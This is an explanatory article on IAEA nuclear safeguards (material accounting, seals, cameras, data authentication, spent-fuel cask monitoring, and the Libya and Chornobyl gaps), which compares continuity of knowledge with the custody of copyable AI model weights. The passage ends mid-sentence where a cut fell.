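# Continuity of Knowledge in Nuclear Safeguards and the Custody of AI Model Weights

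## How inspectors account for nuclear material and keep track of it between visits

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that States use their uranium and plutonium for the peaceful purposes they have promised. Its inspectors count and weigh the material, compare the results with the owner's records, and leave seals and cameras in place to cover the time until they return. Companies that build artificial intelligence also want to control who holds their model weights, the numbers, stored in files, that a trained AI model needs in order to run. Unlike nuclear material, these files can be copied perfectly. Whether the nuclear method can guard them depends on its details, above all on which steps rely on the fact that taking a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves a kilogram less in it.

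### Who declares and who checks

The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes how accounting for nuclear material is divided among three parties. The operator of a facility measures the material that arrives, leaves and is on hand, and keeps the records. A national or regional authority checks the operator and sends reports to the IAEA, which compares them with the facility's records and takes its own measurements. A State must report each month's inventory changes within 30 days of the end of that month, and the balance within 30 days of a physical stocktaking.

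Inspectors look for diversion, which means the removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons or for purposes unknown. Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to find a bomb workshop. They need only show that material has left peaceful use, even if nobody can establish where it went.

The unit of accounting is the material balance area. This is an area, inside or outside a facility, where it is possible to determine the quantity of material in every transfer in or out, and the stock inside whenever necessary. A stockroom with one door and a set of scales at the door would qualify. A large plant may have several such areas, for instance one for powder in process and another for finished fuel. The IAEA draws the boundaries by considering how accurately the operator can close the balance for an area of that size, and where walls, seals or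 cameras can help to show that no material bypassed the scales, because even perfect scales are of little use if material can leave by another route.

### The balance equation

At the end of each accounting period the operator takes stock and closes the balance. The result is the material unaccounted for, or MUF, the difference between the amount that the records imply and the amount that the operator measured:

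MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the period with 500.0 kg of plutonium, receives 120.0 kg and ships 118.0 kg. According to the records, it should then hold 502.0 kg. The operator measures 500.8 kg, so the MUF is 1.2 kg.

Whether a gap of 1.2 kg is worrying depends on how good the measurements are. Every term in the equation has some error, and the operator combines these errors into a single standard deviation for the balance, σMUF, which is 1 kg in this example. The usual test assumes that nothing is missing and checks whether the gap falls within two or three standard deviations of zero. Here, 1.2 kg is within two standard deviations (−2 kg to +2 kg), so the inspectors have no statistical grounds for saying that plutonium is missing. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, as the test assumes, they alone would produce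 a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 23% of periods at a plant that had lost nothing.

They also have no grounds for saying that it hasn't, because the same test would raise an alarm only about one time in five if someone had taken 1.2 kg. This would be intolerable if 1.2 kg were enough for a weapon, so the gap also has to be compared with a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be excluded. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg for plutonium, a figure that allows for losses in processing and is not the same as a critical mass. The gap in the example is 15% of that amount. A loss of 8 kg would be eight standard deviations from zero, and the test would almost never miss it.

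That result depends on an uncertainty of only 1 kg, though, which is hard to achieve with a stock of this size. Under the international standards that the IAEA cites for closing a balance, the expected relative uncertainty is 0.5% in plutonium fabrication and 1% in plutonium reprocessing, where workers dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium from it. For 500 kg, these come to 2.5 kg and 5 kg. With 2.5 kg, a test at two standard deviations would catch the loss of a significant quantity nearly nine times in ten. With 5 kg, the alarm threshold rises to 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity, and the test would catch the loss about one time in three. Larger losses can therefore go undetected in a bigger plant, or in one whose material is harder to measure accurately.

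Slow removal is harder to detect. Someone who took 1.2 kg in each of seven periods would end up with 8.4 kg, but the chance of an alarm in any one period would stay at about one in five. If errors were independent from one period to the next, the chance of at least one alarm in the seven would be about four in five. But a single alarm is weak evidence, because a plant that had lost nothing would also produce at least one in more than a quarter of such runs. Inspectors therefore also add up the MUF over successive periods. If the errors are random and independent, the uncertainty of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of periods, reaching about 2.6 kg after seven, so a total of 8.4 kg stands out clearly. If the whole error comes instead from a badly calibrated instrument that is off by the same amount each time, the uncertainty grows to 7 kg and the theft can't be distinguished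 from measurement error. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which is why inspectors put so much effort into checking the operator's instruments.

The equation also misses some thefts, however accurate the scales are. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft in the accounts. In "diversion into MUF", the diverter takes the material, lets the records show the lower stock, and hopes that the gap will pass for measurement error. In "diversion into D" (D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's), the diverter empties a drum but leaves the records unchanged. The operator then declares a full drum at stocktaking, and the balance closes at zero. Only an inspector who measures that drum will detect the theft, so a MUF of zero is only as reliable as the independent measurements that support it.

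### Items, bulk material and time

All of this applies chiefly to bulk material, meaning liquids, gases, powders, or pellets too numerous to identify one by one. Some of it settles in pipes, filters and other equipment, where operators can only estimate how much there is, and part of that will come out only when someone dismantles the plant. It would therefore be odd for a bulk plant to report a MUF of exactly zero every year.

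Where the material consists of separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies at a reactor or sealed drums in a store, MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a problem, if only a clerical one. Inspectors count the items, read their identity numbers, check that each is intact and test some of them for radiation. Counting alone is not enough, because a State could replace a real assembly with a dummy or borrow material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Borrowing lets the same kilogram of plutonium appear in two inventories, which is the closest anyone can come to duplicating it. To counter this, the IAEA inspects both plants at once, or at short notice.

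Inspection goals cover timeliness as well as quantity, because a method that detected every theft a year late would be of limited use. The quantity component is met if inspectors can conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over a whole accounting period. The timeliness component covers the periodic checks inspectors need to rule out an abrupt diversion during a calendar year, meaning the removal of a significant quantity in a single action. How often they must check depends on the conversion time, which is the time a State would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's estimate pessimistically assumes that the necessary workshops already exist, their staff have rehearsed with substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are finished.

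| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| High enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

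Inspectors need to check material more often the closer it is to being usable in a weapon. An annual stocktaking would come many months too late for plutonium metal. Inspectors therefore make interim checks within the accounting period and rely on equipment that they leave in place between visits.

### Continuity of knowledge

A typical plant runs for most of the year with no inspectors present. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the agency's bulletin, about 280 inspectors spent a little over 14,600 days in the field in 2021, when more than 1,300 facilities and other locations were under safeguards. That averages about 11 inspector-days per location for the year. Because inspectors usually travel in teams of two to ten, they are present at a typical site on even fewer days.

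Continuity of knowledge lets inspectors keep relying on an earlier measurement. It is unbroken, evidence-based knowledge that an item already verified has not been changed, moved or opened. An inspector who measured a drum in March and can show in September that nobody has opened it does not need to measure it again. The IAEA bases three definitions on this idea.

- **Containment** means the structural features of a facility, a container or a piece of equipment that prevent undetected access to an item or its undetected movement. The walls of a vault count, and so does the lid of a cask.
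- **Surveillance** means the collection of information, by an inspector's own observation or by recording devices such as cameras, in order to keep continuity of knowledge.
- A **seal** is a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a containment, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the containment.

The word "undetected" does most of the work in the first definition, and the same thought lies behind the third. A seal gives evidence of entry and does not prevent it; a determined person with a pair of cutters will get through a wire seal in seconds. The seal is also only as good as what surrounds it. To verify one properly an inspector has to examine the seal, the way it was attached and the container itself, because an intact seal on a cask with a hole in the back proves nothing. (The mechanics of seals and cameras are best seen on a cask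 of spent fuel.)

The IAEA describes four uses for seals and cameras. During an inspection, they keep inspectors from counting the same item twice and protect samples on the way to the laboratory. Between inspections, they confirm that a verified stock has not changed, which reduces the need to measure it again. They also protect the inspectors' equipment and papers from tampering. Finally, they "freeze" unverified material until an inspector can measure it. A seal on an unmeasured drum preserves the contents but does not identify them, so it cannot provide the initial knowledge that continuity of knowledge requires.

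It is harder to judge how firm that knowledge is after months or years. An inspector who checks a seal either finds signs of tampering or does not. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper from Purdue University and two US national laboratories, Sandia and Oak Ridge, argues that confidence is better understood as a matter of degree. It depends on the time since the last measurement, which attributes of the item the equipment monitors, whether the data are authentic, what is known about how such systems fail, and the number and kinds of data collected. Both views seem right, since each device gives a yes-or-no result and the inspectorate has to judge how much confidence a series of those results justifies. The IAEA's practice is consistent with this. Where material is difficult to measure again, the agency normally applies two sets of measures,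 so that it still has one if the other fails.

Seals sometimes break by accident, and plant workers sometimes cut them in an emergency. An alarm from a seal or a camera does not necessarily show that anyone has removed material. According to the IAEA, verification of the material itself finally settles the question, so inspectors go back, identify the items and measure them. The rest of the method depends on this fallback, called re-verification, which allows the IAEA to use seals even though they sometimes break.

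It isn't cheap. Inspectors rarely measure everything and instead draw a random sample, whose size follows from a formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to reach the target amount. If a store holds 200 drums, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty at least four, so D is 4. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty drum, the inspectors must measure 88 of the 200. A 50% chance requires measuring 32, and a 20% chance requires 11. If the drums have good seals, the inspectors can often measure far fewer. If they lose confidence in the seals, they may have to measure the larger number, using heavy instruments and wearing protective clothing, and interrupt the operator's work to do so.

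Re-verification works because inspectors can measure plutonium, and the same material can't be in two places at once. If the seals failed in May and inspectors find all 400 kg in June, then nobody is holding 8 kg of it somewhere else, even if the inspectors never learn who opened the door. Finding a weight file intact after a similar gap would not rule out theft, because someone could have copied it in the meantime.

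### From a discrepancy to a conclusion

Most irregularities that inspectors find are mundane, such as two transposed digits or a shipment that one plant recorded in March and another in April. The IAEA calls such an inconsistency a discrepancy, whether it is within the operator's records, between those records and the State's reports, or between the paperwork and what inspectors saw or cameras recorded. The IAEA first looks for an innocent cause. After an inspection, it also sends the State a formal report, usually within 60 days, listing the discrepancies it found and whether they have been resolved.

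An unexplained discrepancy may lead to a finding that declared material is unaccountably missing. If the discrepancy is a significant difference in the inventory, the inspectorate classes it as a possible anomaly. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or that stops the IAEA from drawing a conclusion. The second part of this definition is much broader, and covers a locked door where inspectors have a right of entry, signs of tampering with a camera, an operator who does not follow the agreed measurement methods, and even the failure to reach an inspection objective "regardless of the reason". An anomaly can therefore arise because inspectors cannot see what they need to, even if the State has done nothing with its plutonium.

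The last step is the safeguards conclusion, which the IAEA reviews for each State every year. Its analysts weigh the State's declarations, inspection results and other information such as satellite images, and the IAEA then reports the results to its Board of Governors. A total of 137 States had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. For 2024, the IAEA drew the stronger conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", for 75 of these States. For another 61, it could conclude this only of the material they had declared. A later EU statement to the Board also gives the figure of 75, and lists 63 States as still under evaluation.

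The IAEA (2025) reported safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 States with safeguards agreements. The lack of a conclusion for the other fifteen does not mean that they are under suspicion. The IAEA has singled out States with small quantities protocols, which suspend most of the normal procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. The Board revised the standard text in 2005 because the original restricted inspectors too much. The IAEA now states that it is "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for States that still keep the old version, but it does not accuse them of diverting material.

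"Diverted" means that material has left peaceful use, while "unable to conclude" means that inspectors have too little evidence to say either way. The IAEA can report the second finding without proving a theft, and that finding can still be very serious. The head of the IAEA's statement to the Board that the agency "will not be in a position to provide assurance" about Iran's programme until Iran helped to resolve the outstanding issues was taken seriously. A State that had diverted material would have good reason to prefer the vaguer finding, and could try to bring it about by keeping inspectors out. That is presumably why the definition of an anomaly includes refusals of access as well as missing material.

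### What a weight file is

Model weights, the other side of the comparison, are simpler than a reprocessing plant. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the outputs are good, and the developer then stores them in one or more files as the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights, the much shorter program that describes how to combine them, and enough suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it again.

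The size of the file follows almost entirely from the number of parameters:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A common format uses 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and one with a trillion parameters takes about two terabytes. Labels and layout information add very little. The files a developer saves during training can be several times larger because they also hold the working values needed to resume training.

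Unlike the weight of plutonium in a pipe, the length of a file can be measured exactly, but the same model can be stored in files of different lengths. Engineers routinely round the parameters to fewer bits so that a model will run on cheaper machines. At four bits each, the same 70 billion parameters take up about 35 gigabytes. The smaller file shares hardly any byte sequences with the original, but the model still runs, usually with some loss of quality.

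## A spent fuel cask under seals and cameras

When a seal fails, inspectors have to measure the material again. They can measure a drum of plutonium powder where it stands, but measuring spent fuel in a welded cask may require cutting open a steel canister behind heavy shielding. They therefore depend on seals and cameras for these casks more than almost anywhere else in safeguards.

Spent fuel is fuel that a reactor has used. It comes out in assemblies, bundles of metal rods filled with uranium pellets, and is so radioactive that workers must keep it under several metres of water or behind thick walls. It also contains plutonium that formed while the reactor ran. A typical assembly from a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, contains roughly 4 to 5 kg, so two assemblies hold a significant quantity. In a report from about 2013 on very long-term storage, Argonne National Laboratory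 put the plutonium in reactor cores and spent fuel under safeguards at 136,744 significant quantities, or about 1,090 tonnes. This was more than three quarters of all safeguarded material, measured in significant quantities.

Pools fill up, so operators move the older fuel into casks. A large modern cask holds up to 33 of these assemblies in a sealed metal canister inside a metal or concrete shell. It may stand on a concrete pad for fifty years or more, because permanent repositories have taken decades longer than governments planned. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel within three months. Inspectors would like to cover all 200 three-month periods in those fifty years without opening the cask.

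### From the pool to the pad

The best time to measure the fuel is before loading, while it is still in the pool. Fast electrons from spent fuel make the water around it glow a faint blue, an effect called Cerenkov radiation. An inspector above the pool lines up a sensitive viewing device with the top of each assembly and looks for the glow, which a steel dummy would not produce. The check detects what the IAEA calls a gross defect, an item from which all or most of the declared material is missing.

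An assembly in which someone had replaced some of the rods would have a partial defect, which is harder to find. Inspectors can surround the assembly with a watertight ring of gamma detectors that builds up an image of its cross-section, in which even a single missing rod can show. The IAEA has also authorised a partly autonomous robot that does Cerenkov viewing well enough to find partial defects. Haddal, Finch and colleagues (2018) write in *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Destined for Geological Repositories* that a check for gross defects is enough if nobody could take the assembly apart without leaving obvious traces, as with welded assemblies, and that other assemblies must be tested for partial defects.

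The measurement establishes what is in the assembly only at that moment. An hour later, workers could swap a verified assembly for another, so cameras over the pool record everything from the measurement until the lid is closed. Once the canister is out of the water, crews drain it, dry it and weld or bolt it shut, and another camera records that work.

The journey to the storage area leaves another gap. Argonne describes how instruments cover it at Embalse, a power plant in Argentina whose fuel bundles are smaller than most and so easier to carry off. Workers there weld the bundles into baskets and take each basket in a shielded flask to a concrete silo. A neutron detector on the flask confirms that the basket contains nuclear material and keeps counting on the way, while a camera on the truck records the trip. If someone emptied the basket en route, the neutron count would drop and the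 camera would have pictures from the same minutes. A direction-sensitive gamma monitor on top of the silo registers the basket going down, and would also register it if it came back up before workers had welded and sealed the silo.

No inspector has to be present for any of this. The operator records each day's activities on a form and sends it to the IAEA every week. Inspectors come for a week every 45 days to compare the forms with the recorded data, and they also make unannounced visits. Between visits the recorders stay in cabinets under IAEA seals, because even a complete record would be of little use if the operator could edit it.

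Seals and cameras may have to keep track of the fuel for decades while it sits on the storage pad. In Argonne's typical layout for an outdoor store, each canister has two types of seal and is in clear view of cameras. Inspectors check the operator's records and replace randomly chosen seals to look for tampering. They also look inside randomly chosen casks that the operator has declared empty. Nobody would have had a reason to seal such a cask, so it would be a convenient way to take fuel off the site.

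### How the seals work

A passive seal has no power supply. The one the IAEA has used most is a metal cap that holds the ends of a wire loop. Each cap has an identity number and unique markings, so an inspector can tell the original from a substitute. To check the seal, someone has to take it off and send it to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, so the result arrives after the inspection is over. The IAEA is gradually replacing it with a passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot.

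Some seals are identified by a random pattern, which is harder to forge than a number. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues describe two such seals in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*. One has a loop made from a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and the inspector photographs the pattern made by the uncut ends. A second photograph, taken at the next visit, should match the first. The other seal is a bolt that replaces one of the ordinary bolts on the lid of a dry storage cask. It contains randomly arranged metal discs that an ultrasonic reader can recognise, and a brittle part that breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt.

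Active seals have a battery and an electronic circuit. The model that the IAEA has relied on for years sends pulses of laser light round a fibre loop. The seal records the date and time when the light stops and again when someone closes the loop. Inspectors can connect up to 32 of these seals in a chain and read them all from one end. A successor was in use at eight facilities in four States by mid-2025, and its designers finished a wireless version in 2024.

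Seal evidence is much more useful when it includes the time of opening. An inspector who finds a broken passive seal learns only that someone has opened the loop since the last check, which may have been five months ago. An active seal's log might show that the loop was opened at 14.10 on 3 June and closed six minutes later. The inspector can then look at the camera images from those six minutes and ask the operator who was working there. But the IAEA has to maintain the active seal's batteries and circuits, which can fail without any tampering.

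Whichever type of seal is used, the inspector still has to check how it is attached and examine the container. If the wire is slack enough to slip off, or passes through a bracket that can be unscrewed, someone may be able to remove the lid without damaging the seal. Someone could also cut through the canister wall and weld it shut again, leaving the seal and wire intact.

Checking the container is the hardest part for something as big as a cask. Inspectors can scan its surface with a laser to make a three-dimensional map of its small irregularities, then compare it with a map from an earlier visit. Cutting and rewelding would change the surface. Inspectors used this system on dry storage casks in Canada in 2024. The underside is harder to check because nobody wants to lift a loaded cask every year, so the IAEA runs a seal between the cask and something immovable. If that seal is intact,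 the cask has not moved and nobody has reached its underside.

Seals and cameras work best if the builder has planned for them. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) gives the example of a supplier who designs a dry store so that inspectors can easily attach, check and replace seals, including one that shows the container has not moved. Planning also reduces false alarms, since workers are less likely to block a camera or damage a seal if the plant has a proper place for each. Instead of sealing every cask separately, some stores use a curtain of laser beams that detects anyone entering the area. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed such curtains at five facilities in four States.

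### Cameras and signed data

A safeguards surveillance camera takes still pictures at intervals, which must be short compared with the time a removal would take. If moving a cask took two hours, a camera with a ten-minute interval would photograph the operation about twelve times. It would also produce 52,560 pictures a year, nearly all showing a cask standing still. Review software picks out the frames in which something has changed. More recently, the IAEA has authorised deep-learning image analysis at seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review.

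The camera hangs in the inspected party's building, runs on that party's electricity and may send its pictures over that party's network. Some cameras come from the national or regional authority under joint-use arrangements. Inspectors therefore need a way to show that a picture came from this camera and that nobody has altered it since, which the IAEA calls authentication.

The usual technique is a digital signature. The camera computes a hash of each picture, a short value that changes if any bit of the picture changes, and signs it with a secret key stored inside the camera. Software in Vienna checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them. Changing one pixel would make the check fail. Deleting a picture would not invalidate the signatures on the others, so the signed data must also include a time or a running number that would reveal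 the gap. Encryption keeps outsiders from viewing the pictures, but does not by itself show that they are genuine.

A valid signature shows which camera produced a picture, but not whether the camera was pointing at the right cask or whether someone had opened the camera to get at its key. The cameras therefore sit in housings designed to reveal tampering. If someone has compromised a security-critical part, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the equipment's data or use them for its conclusions, even if the pictures look normal.

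Where the State agrees, the equipment sends pictures, seal logs and state-of-health data to Vienna or a regional office. State-of-health data indicate whether the equipment is working properly and whether anyone may have interfered with it. If a camera broke down on 2 January and the next inspection was on 30 March, nobody would find out for 87 days without these data. That is nearly the whole period within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel. With a daily health report, technicians would know on 3 January and could arrange a repair.

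In its 2025 report, the IAEA gives an availability of more than 99.9% for its cameras, electronic seals and unattended measuring systems. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses, so this means less than one failure per thousand uses. The figure does not measure how well a seal would resist a skilled attacker.

According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin from around 2016, there were more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors at nuclear sites. By June 2025 the safeguards department's register listed about 55,600 active items, which had cost over €259 million, but this broader count includes items at headquarters as well as in 59 States.

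### Seals that testers have defeated

Independent testers have opened and closed many kinds of seal without leaving evidence that a normal inspection would find, so an intact seal does not prove that nobody has opened the container.

It is less clear how much this matters for a cask. A tester at a bench can ruin a dozen samples while learning, but someone at a storage pad has to succeed the first time, on a seal whose random pattern inspectors have already recorded, and often in view of a camera. But the adversary in safeguards is a State, which may have months alone with the seal and a national laboratory to practise in. It would be unwise to assume that it could not do what independent testers have done.

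Every new device needs authorisation before the IAEA puts it into use, and this includes a vulnerability assessment, a formal evaluation of the device's security. The IAEA may do the assessment itself, use external experts, or both. A purely internal review would be weaker evidence of security than an attack by people with no stake in the design.

Even a good assessment covers only the attacks that the reviewers thought of, so the IAEA also uses several measures together. Someone who has learned to defeat one seal still has to deal with a camera, a radiation monitor or another type of seal. Replacing seals at random also helps, because a forged seal may then be examined closely at a time the forger can't predict.

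### Two measures that do not fail together

For material that is hard to measure again, this layering means dual containment and surveillance, which uses two measures that do not fail in the same way, such as a seal on the lid and a camera on the building. According to Haddal and colleagues, if inspectors verified spent fuel at the reactor and the cask has been under successful dual measures ever since, nobody needs to measure the fuel again when it reaches the plant that will pack it for burial.

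For a cask with one seal and one camera, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Seal | Camera record | Continuity of knowledge | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Complete, no access to the cask | Kept | Leave the fuel alone |
| Broken or unreadable | Complete, no access to the cask | Kept, on the camera's evidence | Replace the seal and find the cause |
| Intact | Pictures missing | Kept, on the seal's evidence | Repair the camera |
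| Broken or unreadable | Pictures missing for the same period | Lost | Seal the cask as it is, then re-verify |

The words "for the same period" in the last row make the date of a seal's failure important. Suppose a camera was not working for one day in May, and in September an inspector finds a broken passive seal on the cask. The seal could have broken on any day since the last check, including the day without pictures, so the inspector cannot rule out that someone opened the cask then. With an active seal, the log might show that the loop opened on 3 June, when the camera was working. If the pictures from that day showed a forklift catching the wire, continuity of knowledge would survive. An operator who breaks a seal by accident is supposed to notify the IAEA by the fastest means available, which also helps to establish the date.

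A device that has failed is different from one that has detected something. If the seal is open and the pictures show workers removing the lid, both devices have worked, but the inspectors have an anomaly to resolve and must still measure the fuel.

The two measures must fail independently, because then they will rarely fail together. Suppose a store holds 100 casks, each with two seals of different design, and wear and accidents disable 2% of each type every year. With only one type, the inspectors would have to re-verify about two casks a year. With both, if the failures are independent, the chance that a given cask loses its two seals in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, which is an average of one cask in the whole store every 25 years.

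If some shared cause, such as a careless crane driver, also destroyed both seals at once on one cask in 200 each year, the store would lose continuity on a cask about every two years, more than ten times as often as before. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the shared cause, so putting the seals in different places would help, while buying better seals would make little difference. This calculation is of little use for judging the risk of a deliberate attack, in which someone would try to defeat both seals on the same night.

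Two measures cost more than one, and the IAEA does not use them everywhere. Haddal and colleagues studied drums of plutonium waste on their way from South Carolina to a repository in New Mexico. They thought dual measures would probably be unnecessary during the journey, because inspectors could measure a doubtful drum on arrival. The IAEA requires dual measures once the drums are underground, because nobody can measure them again. When inspectors are less able to check material later, they need more evidence from the time in between.

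### Measuring a closed cask

If both measures fail, the inspectors first put new seals on the cask to preserve whatever is in it. They then have to find out what the cask contains, either from outside or by opening it.

The simplest outside test is to hold a gamma detector against the cask, or against the silo at a plant like Embalse, and look for radiation from caesium-137, which forms when uranium splits. This shows that spent fuel is inside, but not that all of it is there. The IAEA can do somewhat better if it took a "fingerprint", a record of the gamma radiation, when the cask went into storage, because inspectors can take another and compare the two.

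A cask's radiation fingerprint fades over time. Caesium-137 loses half its activity every 30 years, leaving about a tenth after a century. Inspectors can correct for such a regular decline, but other radioactive substances disappear much faster. Caesium-134, with a half-life of two years, is practically gone after twenty. The second fingerprint is therefore weaker than the first and has a different shape, and Argonne National Laboratory warns that the comparison becomes harder the longer the fuel is in storage.

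Shielding is a more basic obstacle. Assemblies on the outside of the bundle absorb much of the gamma radiation from those in the middle. Neutrons get through more easily, but a detector also picks up neutrons from neighbouring casks. A thief would need about two assemblies to get a significant quantity of plutonium, or 6% of a cask that holds 33. Taking them from the middle might make little difference to a reading outside the wall. Argonne lists detecting both gross and partial defects among the main difficulties of long-term storage.

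Some casks and silos for the small bundles used at plants like Embalse have a hollow tube in the concrete, into which inspectors can lower a detector. The readings are far more accurate because they pass through much less shielding, but it is still very difficult to detect that only part of the fuel is missing. Argonne recommends designing other casks for verification too. The gamma ring from the pool can test closed containers, but it has to fit round whatever it measures, so it suits a single assembly much better than a full cask inside a concrete shell. Researchers are also studying muons, particles from cosmic rays that pass through thick rock and concrete, but so far they have assessed this method for repositories only in computer simulations.

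The laser map cannot replace any of these. A perfect match would show only that nobody has cut the canister since the last scan. If the seals on the lid failed in the meantime, someone could have removed the fuel through the top.

Opening the cask would settle the matter, but the operator would have to take it to a pool or a shielded room, cut the weld, lift out the assemblies one at a time for the inspectors to test, and weld them into a canister again. A site whose reactor closed years ago may no longer have a pool. Workers would receive some radiation, and every lift carries a small risk of dropping an assembly. This is expensive but possible for one cask. A failure that affected the whole store could leave inspectors with hundreds of assemblies to test.

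The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes that dry casks will have to be replaced after about 100 years because they degrade. Moving the fuel to new casks would let inspectors measure it directly, but it would also create a gap between the old container and the new one, which inspectors would have to cover with cameras and seals as they did the first time.

### Confirming the data before the weld

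Inspectors can avoid much of this trouble if they discover a missing picture or an unexplained reading before the canister is shut, when an assembly can still be lifted out and checked again. A data review at the next inspection, several weeks later, is too late for that.

The IAEA has therefore developed a near-real-time system, software that compares the instrument data with the operator's declarations while the work is going on. The operator declares, for example, that a particular assembly went into a particular canister that morning. The software looks for the events that this should have produced, such as a movement on camera and a rise in radiation at the right detector. It then checks four things:

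- the instruments have delivered all the required data;
- the operator's declarations have arrived and agree with earlier ones;
- the two sets of information match;
- on that basis, the next step may go ahead.

The operator receives a notification and can start welding. If something does not match, an inspector can investigate while the fuel is still accessible.

In *A Near Real Time System (NRTS) To Semi-automatically Verify The Activities*, Alessandrello, Bertl and Mingrone describe the system at Chornobyl in Ukraine, where a plant is packing spent fuel from the closed reactors for long-term storage. The system sends its notification in less than two hours. In a test with real spent fuel, it automatically verified almost 97% of the activities involved in filling and welding a canister. That is a good result for an operator who does not want to wait for the IAEA, although a single canister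 is a small test. A person presumably had to review the data for the rest, and a plant that fills canisters every week would need inspectors available to do this quickly.

A software check this fast can establish only that the records are complete and consistent with one another. It relies on the measurement in the pool to show that the assembly was genuine, and on seals, housings and signatures to show that the data are genuine. If a deception was already in place when the fuel was measured, no later check would show a mismatch.

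The hardest case will be in Finland, where the operator plans to put spent fuel into copper canisters and bury them about 450 metres underground. *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation* (Alessandrello, Ariciogullari et al., 2024) describes a version of the software for the packing plant and the repository. It is meant to notify the IAEA, the European inspectorate Euratom, the Finnish authority and the operator before workers weld a canister, and again before they place it in the rock. Inspectors would have to act only when a decision is due. The IAEA had a first prototype by mid-2025 and was developing another system for two facilities in Japan.

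Once the fuel is in the repository, inspectors will no longer be able to re-verify it if the record has a gap. This makes the buried canister the nuclear item most like a weight file, for which a later check cannot make up for a gap either. The IAEA has responded by doubling the measures and requiring complete evidence before each irreversible step. Neither precaution relies on the fuel being impossible to copy. The canister still has one advantage over a weight file, because anyone who wanted the fuel back would have to dig through 450 metres of rock. Finnish and Swedish plans include satellite images to look for signs of digging after the repository closes.

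## Gaps in Libya, Ukraine and North Korea

When inspectors lose track of nuclear material, they have to find out how much of it is there now and what happened to it during the gap. They can usually determine the amount by measuring again, if they can reach the material. To learn what happened, they need a record or a physical trace, such as stored camera footage or the composition of a fuel rod. In Libya and Ukraine, inspectors recovered most of what they needed within weeks. In North Korea, a reactor crew moved about 8,000 fuel rods into a storage pond in 1994. The rods still existed afterwards, but inspectors could no longer use them to determine how the reactor had operated in earlier years.

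### Ten drums in Libya

On 14 March 2023, IAEA inspectors reached a store in southern Libya, in territory the government did not control. Libya had declared that the store held uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills produce from mined ore, but ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, informed member States the next day in a confidential statement, which Reuters quoted in *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member States*, carried by Creamer Media. The IAEA had planned the inspection for 2022 but postponed it because of the security situation.

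The delay mattered because the inspectors learned of the loss only by visiting the site, and an empty space on a warehouse floor does not show when the drums left. The amount was less alarming than it sounds. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so the drums held roughly 18 kg of that isotope, about a quarter of a significant quantity, and a State would have to enrich the uranium before using it in a bomb. The IAEA nevertheless described the case as a "loss of knowledge", according to ASIS International's *UN Watchdog More than 2 Tons of Natural Uranium Missing*.

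About a day after the news broke, a general of the Libyan National Army, one of the country's rival forces, said that the uranium had been found about 5 km from the warehouse, The Conversation reports. Inspectors returned on 21 March and saw people moving the uranium back into the warehouse, according to Libya Security Monitor's *IAEA inspectors locate most of the missing uranium in southern Libya* (2023). Three days later, the IAEA told member States that most of the uranium was at the site, according to a Reuters report in China Daily, *IAEA* (2023). The two locations could both be right if the uranium was being returned. On 26 March, the IAEA said that a "relatively small amount" was still unaccounted for and that it was comparing the quantities at the site with those it had verified earlier.

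With the drums back in the store, inspectors could weigh and sample them and, if the quantities matched, close the account without knowing who had taken them. But they needed to know what had happened to the material that was still missing. It might have spilled in the desert or been sold, and measuring the recovered drums could not show which.

### Chornobyl's missing data

Russian forces seized the closed Chornobyl power plant in Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 8 March the IAEA announced that its monitoring systems there had stopped transmitting data remotely, as AFP reported in The Moscow Times' *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems* (2022). It also stopped receiving data from Zaporizhzhia, another Ukrainian plant under Russian control. Grossi was concerned because both sites held large amounts of nuclear material, including spent or fresh fuel, according to Ukrinform's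 *IAEA loses control over systems that monitor nuclear material*.

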